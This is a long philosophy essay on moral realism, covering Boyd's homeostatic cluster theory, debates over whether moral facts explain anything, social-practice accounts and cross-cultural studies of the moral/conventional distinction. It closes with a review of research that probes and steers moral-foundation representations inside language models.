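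In the 1980s Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink defended a form of naturalism called *Cornell realism*, after the university where Boyd and Sturgeon taught. They hold that goodness is a natural property like those that scientists study, even if nobody can define it in the terms of physics. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) proposes that goodness is a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that mechanisms hold together, as they do the properties of a biological species. Boyd works out this version of moral realism to show that realism is plausible, without claiming to prove that the proposal is true.

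### Goods that support one another

Boyd starts from human needs, which can be physical, medical, psychological or social. The psychological and social ones probably include needs for friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. Whatever satisfies an important need is a human good. Boyd thinks we have to discover by observation which needs people have.

He then claims that under a wide range of conditions these goods support one another. Suppose Maya has close friends, good health and a job whose hours she can choose. Each of these can help to maintain the other two:

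| | Effect on friendship | Effect on health | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendship** | | A friend notices that she is ill and drives her to a clinic | A friend gives her a room while she looks for a better job |
| **Health** | She has the energy to visit people and help them | | She can earn a living and doesn't depend on relatives who would decide things for her |
| **Autonomy** | She can make time for friends and avoid people who exploit her | She can rest or see a doctor when she needs to | |

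The links work only when people have the goods in balance. If Maya goes drinking with her friends every night, friendship will damage her health. The links also depend on other people. A new manager who made Maya work every evening would break several of them. Boyd therefore adds the psychological and social mechanisms that hold the goods together. He thinks they probably include mutual respect, democracy, egalitarian social relations, rules of courtesy and access to education.

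On his view, moral goodness is this cluster of goods together with its mechanisms. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps people obtain the goods or strengthens the mechanisms.

Goods can still conflict. If Maya's father falls ill and needs company all day, his health conflicts with her control over her own life. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. An engineer has to balance economy, comfort and performance, but can also look for technology that improves all three. Maya might share the care with her brother. The town might also open a day centre, which would give her father better care and Maya more freedom.

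The cluster belongs to a society, not just to one person's life. Boyd claims that when the mechanisms are working, meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's. For example, Maya's health is good for the friends she looks after. This claim makes his theory different from egoism, but also harder to confirm.

Because the cluster is loose, some moral questions may have no answer, just as there may be no answer to which of two people with different ailments is healthier. Boyd expects this to be rare in real life. The goods usually occur together, so moral theories that weigh them differently will mostly recommend the same actions. The theories disagree more about cases that philosophers invent, because those cases can separate the goods.

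### How "good" refers to the cluster

Boyd argues that people who call something good can be talking about a cluster of needs, even though few of them have such a cluster in mind and many have believed that goodness is whatever God commands. On his theory of *causal regulation*, a word refers to a kind if there are causes that tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These causes may include ways of recognising clear examples, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. Biologists before Darwin were wrong about why species exist, but they were still talking about species because observation kept correcting much of what they said.

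Observation could correct moral beliefs in a similar way. People can recognise many of their own needs and other people's, and they can see what happens when a society tries a new arrangement. Boyd thinks that nobody could have understood, before the first limited democracies existed, how democracy helps meet human needs. He also thinks the example of those democracies helped people see how wrong slavery was.

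Boyd considers the objection that powerful people's interests have regulated moral words instead. Many people in the sixteenth century accepted the divine right of kings, and this belief served kings and aristocrats. Boyd agrees that it did, but replies that calling the king's power a "right" would not have helped the king unless talk of rights was often connected with other people's needs. Similarly, he argues, racist claims about intelligence can be used to justify keeping Black people in bad jobs only because "intelligence" refers to something real in other contexts.

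This reply shows that talk of rights must have had some use besides supporting kings, but that use need not have tracked human needs. Villagers who were used to respecting one another's customary rights to inherit fields might have accepted a king's right to inherit a country for the same reason. The word "right" would then have been connected with norms in force, the rules that a group follows, expects others to follow and enforces. Some philosophers think that moral words pick out only such norms, and Boyd's example doesn't show that they are wrong.

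*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* discusses an objection by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagine a planet where a different property regulates the word "good" and argue that its people would still disagree with us about what is good, not just use the word for something else. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) attributes a different account of reference to Brink, in which moral words refer to whatever properties people need to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. The paper argues that this account commits him to anti-realism about truth, which would be a problem for a moral realist.

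### Whether moral facts explain anything

Even if "good" refers to a cluster of needs, a sceptic may say that moral facts never help explain what happens. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared ethics with physics. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation is that a proton passed through the chamber. When somebody sees children burning a cat and thinks it wrong, Harman says the observer's psychology completely explains the thought. His broader thesis, as stated in MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that moral facts are not part of the best explanation of any non-moral fact we have reason to believe in.

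According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Sturgeon takes Harman to mean that we would have thought burning the cat was wrong even if it had not been. Sturgeon replies that burning a cat could fail to be wrong only if it were a very different act, perhaps because cats felt no pain, and in that case we might not have thought it wrong. The wrongness of the act therefore seems to affect what we think.

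A sceptic can answer that the cat's pain makes the difference and that mentioning wrongness adds nothing. This answer is less of a problem for a naturalist than for someone who thinks wrongness is a fact beyond the natural ones. If wrongness consists in facts about suffering and needs, an explanation that mentions the suffering already mentions part of what makes the act wrong. The naturalist still has to show that the moral category explains something the individual facts do not.

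Injustice may be a projectible category, as "married" is when it helps someone predict a couple's budget. *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* calls injustice a well-worn example and credits an early version to Brink. Suppose people revolt in three colonies. Taxes leave them hungry in the first, officials seize their land in the second, and courts let soldiers beat them in the third. A historian who looked only at hunger would miss two of the revolts. But if all three governments frustrate people's needs and give them no way to object, "unjust" may help her predict a revolt in a fourth colony with a different grievance.

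The strongest competing explanation is that people revolted because they *believed* their governments were unjust. A realist can reply that hunger, seizures and beatings produced the belief, so the injustice explains the revolt by explaining the belief. To test this, the historian would need to check whether injustice still predicts revolt where nobody is agitating against the government, and whether skilful agitators can start revolts against just governments. If revolts depended entirely on agitators, she would have little reason to mention injustice.

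Sturgeon's own historical example is slavery, an ancient institution that first met widespread moral opposition in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and French- and English-speaking North America. He explains this by arguing that the slavery practised by these societies was worse than earlier forms and worse than slavery in Latin America. A historian could test this by comparing death rates, punishments and chances of freedom, but would also have to rule out other explanations, such as differences in the societies' newspapers and churches. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Sturgeon sometimes seems to argue only that we reasonably use moral explanations. That is easier to establish than the claim Harman denied, that moral explanations are ever the best available.

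### Why goodness resembles a recession

Khalidi's two questions show how goodness, as Boyd understands it, depends on minds. Goodness can exist without anyone having attitudes towards it, because friends could improve one another's health in a society where nobody had the idea of moral goodness. A particular thing can also be good without anyone regarding it as good, since the day centre could be good for the town even if every resident considered it a waste of money. Goodness therefore belongs in the same class as recession, not money.

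Goodness still depends on minds, and not only causally. Friendship and control over one's life partly consist of mental states, so a world without minds would contain neither, just as it would contain no recessions.

Some of Boyd's mechanisms depend on people's attitudes, but these need not be attitudes towards goodness. Democracy, for example, exists only if people accept that votes decide who holds office, and they can accept this without thinking democracy is good. In the same way, people can use money, and so make recessions possible, without any idea of a recession. Moral beliefs can also strengthen the cluster, because people who think it good to visit the sick will probably visit them more often. The cluster then depends causally on these beliefs, but they are not part of what goodness is, just as a government's beliefs about recessions may help to prevent one without being part of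 what a recession is.

Boyd says that moral truth is "largely" independent of moral opinion. On his view, feelings can still matter. If a policy makes Maya lonely, her loneliness is part of what makes the policy bad, but whether it is bad doesn't depend on whether she or anyone else thinks it is.

This independence of opinion separates Boyd's realism from a view that bases morality on social practices, though both make morality depend on minds. Suppose a town sends its old people to live alone on distant farms, where they are ill and friendless, and everyone, including the old people, considers this proper. No norm in force condemns the custom, so if being wrong just means breaking such a norm, the custom is not wrong. On Boyd's view the whole town may be mistaken, as it might be about whether it is in a recession, because the old people's illness and loneliness don't depend on what anyone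 thinks of the custom.

### Whether the goods really occur together

All of this assumes that the cluster exists, which Boyd describes as an optimistic empirical claim. It is easy to look for the wrong evidence. Suppose an estate has 100 owners and 100 servants:

| | Control their own time | In good health |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners** | 90% | 90% |
| **Servants** | 10% | 30% |

If health and control over time are independent within each group, then 84 of the 100 people who control their time are healthy (0.9 × 90 owners + 0.3 × 10 servants), compared with 36 of the 100 who do not control their time (0.9 × 10 owners + 0.3 × 90 servants). A survey would therefore show that the two goods tend to occur together. But the owners have free time because the servants work long hours, and those hours make the servants ill. The goods thus cluster within individual lives even though one group benefits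 from what harms the other.

Boyd's claim is about how meeting one person's needs affects other people. A researcher could test it by shortening the servants' hours and measuring the health and free time of both groups. If the owners lost as much as the servants gained, the goods would be competing. If the servants caught fewer infections and passed fewer on to the owners, both groups might gain.

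Evidence about equality also matters, because Boyd counts egalitarian relations among the mechanisms. *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* cites Pickett and colleagues (2006) for an apparent link between income inequality and mental illness. If inequality causes mental illness, the link supports Boyd. But poverty or weak public services might cause both, and even a proven effect would confirm only one of the many causal links he needs.

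### Why this cluster is the good one

The estate has a self-sustaining cluster of its own. Servants who cannot read have trouble finding other work, and without it they cannot save enough to leave. The owners serve as magistrates and punish anyone who runs away. If a servant starts a school, an owner closes it. These properties occur together, mechanisms restore them after a disturbance, and an observer could use them to make accurate predictions. So being a homeostatic cluster cannot make something good.

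Boyd does not have to say that the estate's cluster is moral goodness, because it consists largely of frustrated needs, while his consists of satisfied ones. He supports the choice of needs by pointing out that we identify moral words in other languages by their role in discussions of human goods and harms. If a translator found a word that people applied to whatever kept servants obedient, however much it hurt them, she would have little reason to translate it as "morally good".

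Boyd's cluster contains only human goods, so leaving a dog alone all day would be bad only if it affected people. But people call cruelty to animals wrong because of what it does to the animals. If we go by how people use moral terms, the cluster should probably include some animals' needs too, and it is less clear that meeting those needs supports the human goods.

Boyd describes what he considers the most plausible way for his theory to fail. Human goods might form two or more stable clusters, each of which neglects something important. For example, relatives in one society might live together so that nobody is lonely, while the elders choose everyone's job and spouse. In another society, people might choose for themselves but often grow old alone. Human nature might make any combination of the two societies' advantages unstable. Moral teaching might also make children feel a stronger need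 for company in the first society and for independence in the second. What was good for people would then depend partly on their society's moral beliefs.

Boyd accepts that this would refute moral realism as people ordinarily understand it. But he denies that it would make goodness conventional, because the dependence would be causal. Teaching would help shape people's needs, but those needs would determine what was good for them, and a society could still be wrong about how to meet them. This seems right, though it would leave a moral realist unable to say which society had the better arrangement.

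*Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Sharon Street. She argues that if two communities use "good" for different natural properties, no standard independent of both communities' values determines whose use is better. Timothy Williamson replied in 2025 that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths, and that one property may mark a more natural division than the other. Clarke-Doane accepts that Street's objection does not refute realism, but he thinks the more serious problem is practical.

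### Why anyone should care

Boyd admits that someone could know what is good and be indifferent to it, but he appeals to sympathy to explain why this is unusual. Imagining ourselves in another person's position helps us recognise what that person needs, and it also tends to make us care. Someone without sympathy will therefore usually be worse at judging what is good and less inclined to do it. Some con artists may be exceptions, who understand people's needs through a theory of psychology and use that knowledge to exploit them.

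This is a reasonable explanation of why most people care to some extent. But people often sympathise more with their friends than with strangers, and an owner on the estate may feel nothing for his servants. Boyd can say that the owner is probably missing facts about how badly off they are. If he learned those facts and still felt nothing, Boyd's theory would imply that he was treating them badly, but not that he was being irrational.

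Clarke-Doane's problem remains even for people who care. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but we "ought-twin" not to, where ought-twin is a different property. We can know all the facts about both properties and still have to decide which to follow. Learning that one of them is more natural won't help. He borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. If the foods one community calls tasty all happen to share a chemical element, its word may mark a more natural division, but that doesn't give its members better taste.

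We can't settle the matter by sympathy either, because we may sympathise with all six people. Clarke-Doane thinks the problem arises for every theory on which moral judgments state facts, even if the facts are non-natural. He says we can avoid it only by holding that judging what we ought to do is itself a kind of decision, not a belief about a fact. So his argument is no reason to prefer another realist theory to Boyd's.

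## Whether moral concepts pick out social practices

On Boyd's theory, goodness depends on what people need, not on what they believe is good. Other philosophers think moral words pick out something more like money or marriage, which depend on how people in a society treat one another. To compare these views, we need to separate three things that "wrong" might pick out. A famous duel shows how they can differ.

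### Hamilton's duel

In July 1804, Vice President Aaron Burr shot Alexander Hamilton, a former Treasury Secretary, in a duel in New Jersey. Hamilton died the next day. He had written beforehand that he strongly opposed duelling on religious and moral grounds, but he fought, partly because he expected to lose his influence in public life if he refused.

| What "wrong" might track | How to find out | Duelling in 1804 |
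|---|---|---|
| How people use the word | Record what they call wrong | Hamilton and many clergymen condemned it |
| Norms in force | Observe what people do, expect and punish | Among politicians, a man who refused a challenge risked disgrace |
| What is wrong whatever anyone thinks | Disputed | Disputed |

An observer who knew only that Hamilton condemned duelling would have expected him to refuse Burr's challenge, but one who knew the code of honour among politicians could have predicted that he would fight. Duelling was illegal, but Burr never stood trial for it, so the code was a better guide than the law to what each man had to fear. Both observers could have made their predictions without knowing whether it is wrong to shoot a man over an insult.

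### Agreements, needs and feelings

Some philosophers deny that there is anything further to know. Gilbert Harman doubted that moral facts explain what we observe, but he didn't conclude that there are none. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that judgments about what someone morally ought to do depend on an implicit agreement, in which people intend to act in certain ways if others do too. He gave the example of a contract killer whose criminal "family" brought him up to despise outsiders. Harman thought we could call this man an enemy, but that we would misuse language if we said he ought not to kill his victim, because he is not part of the agreement that would give him a reason not to.

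The best evidence for Harman's view is that it explains why most people think it is much worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. If rich and poor people had to agree on rules, both would gain from a rule against harm, but the rich would resist a strong duty to help, so we should expect them to compromise on a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help. This explanation also makes the view uncomfortable, because it means that our duties partly reflect who had the power to bargain.

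David Copp's theory in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995) allows that a whole society can be mistaken about what is wrong. Roughly, an act is wrong relative to a society if it breaks the moral code that the society would be rational to choose, given its needs and values. For example, a society needs its members to cooperate, and a code that leads politicians to kill one another probably makes cooperation harder. If so, duelling was wrong in 1804 even if everyone approved of it. A harder case for Copp is a society that could meet its needs while treating a small minority cruelly. He could say that the victims' resentment would threaten cooperation, but then the wrongness of cruelty would depend on how much trouble the victims could cause.

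In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz bases wrongness on moral *sentiments*, which he defines as dispositions to feel certain emotions. Someone who disapproves of stealing tends to feel angry when others steal and guilty if she steals. For Prinz, an act is wrong relative to people who have such a sentiment towards it. This explains why people who judge an act wrong usually want to avoid it, which Boyd had to explain by appealing to sympathy. But it also implies that duelling was wrong relative to the clergymen who condemned it and not relative to the gentlemen who admired it.

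A clergyman and a duellist seem to contradict each other, yet on Prinz's view both may be right. Prinz can reply that they disagree in what they feel and in what they want others to feel. That is a real conflict, but the clergyman probably thought the duellist was mistaken, not just that he felt differently.

### Sorting moral rules from conventions

If moral concepts pick out a kind of social practice, something should distinguish moral rules from rules about dress or table manners. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to test whether children make this distinction. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, describes his method. A child hears that one pupil pushed another off a swing, or that a pupil wore pyjamas to school. The researcher asks whether this was wrong and why, whether it would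 still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school.

By their fourth birthday, most children said that hurting someone would be wrong whatever the authorities said, and wrong elsewhere too. But they treated the rule about pyjamas as local, and thought that someone in charge could change it. Researchers have found the same pattern in adults, in people of several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children.

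These answers form a cluster, so some philosophers suggest that moral judgment is a natural kind in psychology. The members of that kind would be judgments, not acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses William Frankena's distinction between "moral" as opposed to "non-moral" and "moral" as opposed to "immoral". Burr's friends might have regarded the code of honour as a moral matter, but that wouldn't show that following it was right.

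The first challenge to Turiel came from studies of acts that seem to hurt nobody. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, thought it seriously immoral for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed eating chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation. Both groups might therefore have condemned harm but disagreed about what causes it.

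Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tried to remove this difficulty by asking people directly whether anyone was hurt. In one of their stories, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs, but social class made a bigger difference than city. Haidt asked about punishment and foreign customs but not about the decisions of authorities, so his study isn't an exact test of Turiel's claim.

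### Permission to hurt people

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked the opposite question, whether people always treat harmful acts as moral wrongs in Turiel's sense. They noticed that researchers had nearly always used schoolyard examples of harm, even in a study of psychopathic murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each person two versions of a story. In one of the stories, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy. She breaks the law and disobeys her principal in one version, and has permission in the other. The table gives the percentage who said each act was OK.

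| Act | When prohibited | When not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Participants' judgments also depended on when the act took place. Many thought it had been acceptable to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was smaller for slavery, which 11% said had been acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said had been acceptable in the American South.

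These results are a problem for the claim that people judge every harmful act wrong whatever the authorities say. But in four of the six stories in the table, most people still rejected the act when nobody had prohibited it. Permission may also change what the act is. A commando whose superiors openly include rough treatment in his training is in a different position from one whose sergeant beats him against orders. Paulo Sousa and colleagues argue that people see harm as a moral wrong only when they think it unjust. If so, some participants may have applied the same rule against unjust harm to different facts. The order in which people read the two versions of a story also affected their answers for most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret this.

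In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults to judge the acts in seven stories, including theft, rape and wife-beating. They used a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", which can show differences of degree that a yes-or-no question can hide. The participants lived in five small-scale societies (in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia), a Ukrainian village and urban California. In every society, people judged such acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. In four of the seven, people also judged them less bad if a local authority had said they were "not bad". This pattern is called moral parochialism, and *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports it in Seoul and Los Angeles too.

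People generally didn't think that distance or permission made the acts acceptable. Someone may also think an act is just as wrong but rate it less bad because she blames the person less, for example if he grew up where everybody did it. So the study counts against the idea that people condemn wrongs equally strongly wherever they happen, but not against the idea that people think the same acts are wrong wherever they happen.

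### Eating with the hands and spitting in the street

Two studies by the psychologist Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues give more reason to doubt the distinction itself. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) gave stories to 266 students in Mongolia. Students who called an act wrong were asked whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted disagreed, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone thought it fine. In the two stories about harm, 69 of the 81 responses that called the act wrong (85%) also called it wrong in both of these cases. In two stories about conventions, one of them about eating with the hands, 41 of 62 did (66%). The students treated harm differently from manners, but most of those who called bad manners wrong thought they would be wrong whatever an authority or another country thought.

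Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) asked similar questions of 566 participants, mostly students, at a university in north-eastern China. Participants firmly believed that uncivilised behaviour, like harm and unfairness, was wrong. The best predictor of this belief about uncivilised behaviour was whether they thought the act *bu wenming*, or uncultured, although harm and unfairness also helped to predict it. In earlier research by Emma Buchtel and colleagues, Chinese participants were more likely to apply the usual translation of "immoral" to spitting in the street than to killing people. The 2019 sample came from one university and was 84% women, so it can't represent China, but its results are consistent with the earlier research.

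In *Morality: A Historical Invention* (2018), Machery uses findings like these to argue that people everywhere have norms, but that only some societies have come to sort them into moral and non-moral ones. Nietzsche had made a narrower historical claim in 1887, about particular ideals rather than the whole category of morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought resentful leaders had introduced ideals such as humility to undermine an aristocracy.

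Linguistic evidence gives Machery some support. According to *Indefinable, relative omnipresence* (2016), Mongolians judge conduct more by *yos* than by ideas of good and evil. The word is translated as "custom" but also implies an order of the world. Still, people can draw a distinction without having a word for it, and the Mongolian students did respond differently to harm. Children's early success on Turiel's task is some evidence against Machery, but four-year-olds have already learned a great deal from adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgments.

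If Machery is right, morality could still be real in the societies that have it, as money is, even though people invented both. But a researcher could not assume that findings about moral judgment in Chicago would hold in Ulan Bator.

"Moral" may also cover several kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals with different compositions. If anger and retaliation sustain rules against harm, while disgust sustains rules about food, then a reform that stopped people retaliating might weaken the first set of rules but not the second. Someone who treated both as "morality" would have expected them to change together.

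### The argument from prediction

The idea that moral concepts pick out social practices can now be put as an argument:

1. Moral concepts are projectible.
2. A projectible category picks out a real kind if some mechanism keeps the properties of its members together.
3. For moral concepts, the mechanism is human practice, such as teaching, blaming, apologising and punishing.
4. Moral concepts therefore pick out real kinds that depend on human practice.
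5. We can explain why predictions based on these concepts succeed without supposing that anything is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks.

The first step is most plausible for specific concepts, such as promise-breaking, within one community. "Wrong" by itself is less useful for prediction, because people apply it to acts that have little else in common, and because, like Hamilton, they don't always avoid what they call wrong.

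The second step must be restricted to categories that support predictions about discovered properties, not just decreed ones. If a historian found that men who refused challenges had trouble borrowing money, although the code of honour didn't mention credit, that would be evidence that the code had picked out a kind.

The third step is probably too narrow. On Turiel's view, a child who sees another child get hurt can work out that hitting is wrong without being told. Edward Royzman and colleagues suggest that people are born with something like a prohibition on harming others, which gives some of the rules they learn a special status. If either view is right, practice is only part of the mechanism. The argument can allow for this by adding human psychology to the third step, since neither a child's reasoning nor an inborn prohibition has to be a response to stance-independent facts.

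The fourth step is the weakest, because a concept can be useful for prediction even when nothing fits it. In a village that believes in witches, someone who learns that a woman "is a witch" can predict that neighbours will avoid her and blame her when cattle die. Gossip and fear make these reactions occur together. The people taken to be witches form a real kind, though none of them is a witch. Similarly, "wrong" might help us predict what people will condemn even if nothing were wrong.

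Defenders of the argument can reply that "witch" implies magical powers, which nobody has, whereas "wrong" may imply nothing so specific. People can also be mistaken about the nature of something they succeed in talking about, as they were about species before Darwin. This reply works if being wrong is just breaking a certain kind of norm. It fails if "wrong" also means that everyone has a reason to avoid the act, whether or not any norm forbids it. We can't tell which is true from the success of the predictions.

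### What a practice might be tracking

The fifth step is correct, but it doesn't refute robust moral realism. Surgeons wash their hands because their teachers trained them to and their colleagues would complain if they didn't. Someone could predict their behaviour from these facts without knowing anything about germs. But germs are part of the reason hospitals adopted the practice and kept it. A robust realist can likewise say that teaching and blame keep norms against cruelty in force, but that people may have adopted those norms because they recognised that cruelty is wrong.

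This claim is much harder to test than the claim about germs. We can test the germ claim by counting infections after washing with plain water and after washing with disinfectant. To test whether wrongness had any influence, we would need two acts that were alike in every other respect, including the pain they caused, but only one of which was wrong. Nearly all moral realists agree there can be no such pair. So, as with the burning cat, a sceptic can always say that people noticed only the pain.

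Predictive success therefore supports robust realism no more than it supports the rival explanation. It doesn't count against robust realism either, because robust realists don't have to claim that moral facts improve predictions. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments go further and claim that the origins of our moral beliefs give us reason to doubt that those beliefs track such facts. A neural network that predicts human moral judgments well doesn't change the case for or against robust realism.

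### A real norm without real authority

Turiel's results are compatible with this approach, though they seem to count against it. If people think hitting would be wrong even where everyone allowed it, "wrong" apparently can't refer to the norms in force. But a rule that depends on our practices can apply to people who don't share them, as in Epstein's example of Genghis Khan. Similarly, a student who says that spitting would be wrong in a country where nobody minded it may be applying her own society's norm there. Her answer shows how widely she applies the norm, but not whether it has any basis beyond her society.

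A more serious worry is that a norm can be real without having authority. The code of honour was real, and Hamilton was right to expect that he would suffer for breaking it, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have obeyed it. Norms against duelling were also real among the clergy, and if being real were enough to give a norm authority, Hamilton would have been bound both to fight and to refuse. Guala similarly says that his own theory of institutions can't distinguish good institutions from bad ones, and that this is a task for ethics.

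Harman, Copp and Prinz each try to explain what gives a practice's norms authority over people. Harman holds that a norm binds those who have taken part in the agreement behind it, and Prinz that it binds a person through her own sentiments. Copp appeals to the norms a society would be rational to choose, which leaves the most room for criticizing the norms in force, since the two may differ. But each answer adds a claim about reasons to the facts about what people do and expect. Someone could accept every prediction based on the norms of 1804 and still reject all three claims. Whether an account based on practices can justify reforming them depends on such claims about reasons.

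### Whether to call this realism

Realism about norms is different from moral realism. Anyone who thinks that norms in force have undiscovered causes and effects is a realist about norms, just as an economist can be a realist about money. But moral realism is a view about whether moral claims are true. "Refusing a challenge brought disgrace" is a claim about how people behaved, so a pacifist and a duellist could both accept it and still disagree about whether duelling is wrong.

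Copp calls his theory realist, and he has a better claim to the name. On his theory, "duelling is wrong" can be true in a society where everybody approves of duelling, so its truth doesn't depend on what people happen to think. It does depend partly on the society's values and on what the society would be rational to choose, so it isn't stance-independent in the sense that robust realism requires. It seems fair to call this a moderate realism, but it would be misleading to use the same name for the view that "wrong" simply means "against the norms in force". On that view, the politicians of 1804 could have made it wrong to refuse a duel just by continuing to shun men who refused.

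## How to judge what a neural network's moral concepts track

Suppose a neural network learned to predict text from the sermons, letters and newspapers of 1804. It would have to predict condemnation when continuing a sermon on duelling, and disgrace when continuing a report about a politician who had refused a challenge. If researchers then found a representation of "wrong" inside the network, it might track what people called wrong, what they punished, or what damaged their lives. The network's answers about theft or murder would not show which, because people condemn and punish both, and both do damage. Some researchers therefore study how networks represent moral concepts internally.

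### How researchers find a concept inside a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the model's *representation* of the text at that layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to decide whether the text is, say, about cruelty. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists. *Steering* means adding a multiple of that direction to the representation while the model is running, to see whether its output changes.

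Suppose each list had only two numbers. Sentences about cruelty average (4, 5) and sentences about bad manners average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence at (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This is closer to the average cruelty sentence's score of 6.4 than to the average manners sentence's 1.4, so the new sentence looks more like cruelty. To steer the model, researchers could add twice the direction to a representation at (1, 1), moving it to (2.2, 2.6) and raising its score from 1.4 to 3.4. If the model then condemned the act more strongly, the direction would affect the model's behavior as well as help researchers classify sentences.

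A successful probe shows that a model has learned a category, but not that anything belongs to it, since a model could also learn a direction for "witch".

### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Most of this work uses *moral foundations theory*, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A later version adds liberty.

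Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five moral foundations in 14 models from four families. Seven were *base* models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The team began with short scenarios written by psychologists, such as one in which a girl laughs at a pupil who forgets her lines in a school play. They used a language model to expand the set to about 200 scenarios per foundation, and added about 200 more that described breaches of social norms. These added scenarios were a control that follows Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. Without them, a direction might only mark that somebody had broken a rule. The team found each direction by subtracting averages, as in the example above.

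They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, posts about each foundation tended to score higher along its direction than comparison posts did. Models therefore acquire these distinctions by predicting text, before developers train them how to behave. But the scores overlapped a great deal. The base models separated authority best, and a randomly chosen authority post typically outscored a randomly chosen comparison post about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For loyalty the figure was 56%. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts most, which makes the separation look better than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

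It is also unclear what the comparison posts were about, since the paper calls them both "Social Norm" and "non-moral". If they weren't about breaking rules, the result shows that models distinguish moral talk from other talk, but not that they distinguish cruelty from bad manners.

To test steering, Yu and colleagues gave the models a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation roughly in proportion, and subtracting it lowered the score. The additions were at most a fifth of the usual size of a representation. At those sizes, scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the team checked, so steering had left their general abilities largely intact.

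The directions therefore affect what the models do, but it is harder to say what the directions represent. The team also split the models' representations into many narrower features and examined those closest to each direction. In one Llama model, the features closest to the authority direction included one that responded to job titles such as "assistant professor" and another that responded to company hierarchies. These features concern organisations rather than whether people ought to obey. Steering towards "authority" may raise agreement with statements about obedience partly by making the model's text more about institutions.

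The team also tested whether the effect reached beyond one questionnaire. Moral foundations theory links care with liberal politics and authority with conservative politics. When the team steered the models from authority towards care, answers to a different questionnaire about values moved in the expected direction in 64 of 84 cases. But answers to a question about political views moved as expected in only four of the 14 models.

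### Six probes on three small models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how the directions for different foundations relate to one another. The study uses a separate probe for each of the six foundations at every layer of three models from the Allen Institute for AI. For each foundation, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, each containing one sentence with moral content and one neutral sentence of similar length and topic. After training on 32 of the pairs, the probes correctly classified nearly all the sentences in the remaining eight.

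The study compares directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosines near 1 would suggest that the model had a single notion of moral content, and cosines near 0 that the foundations had nothing in common. In the smallest model the average was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral concepts, including sentiment, verb tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013, or about 89 degrees.

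The moral directions therefore share something, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it may be emotional charge, because the study has no control sentences that are emotional but not moral. Another weakness is that the comparison uses verb tense and topic, which have little to do with each other, so we would not expect their directions to be similar. Six related subjects, such as six kinds of illness, would be a fairer comparison, and their directions might share something too.

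The small number of sentences is another problem. In the smallest model, each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but was trained on only 64 sentences, which many different directions could separate. In the largest model, Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios. The cosines between these directions and those from the model-written sentences ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. The lowest, for authority, corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular. But five scenarios per foundation are too few to estimate a direction precisely.

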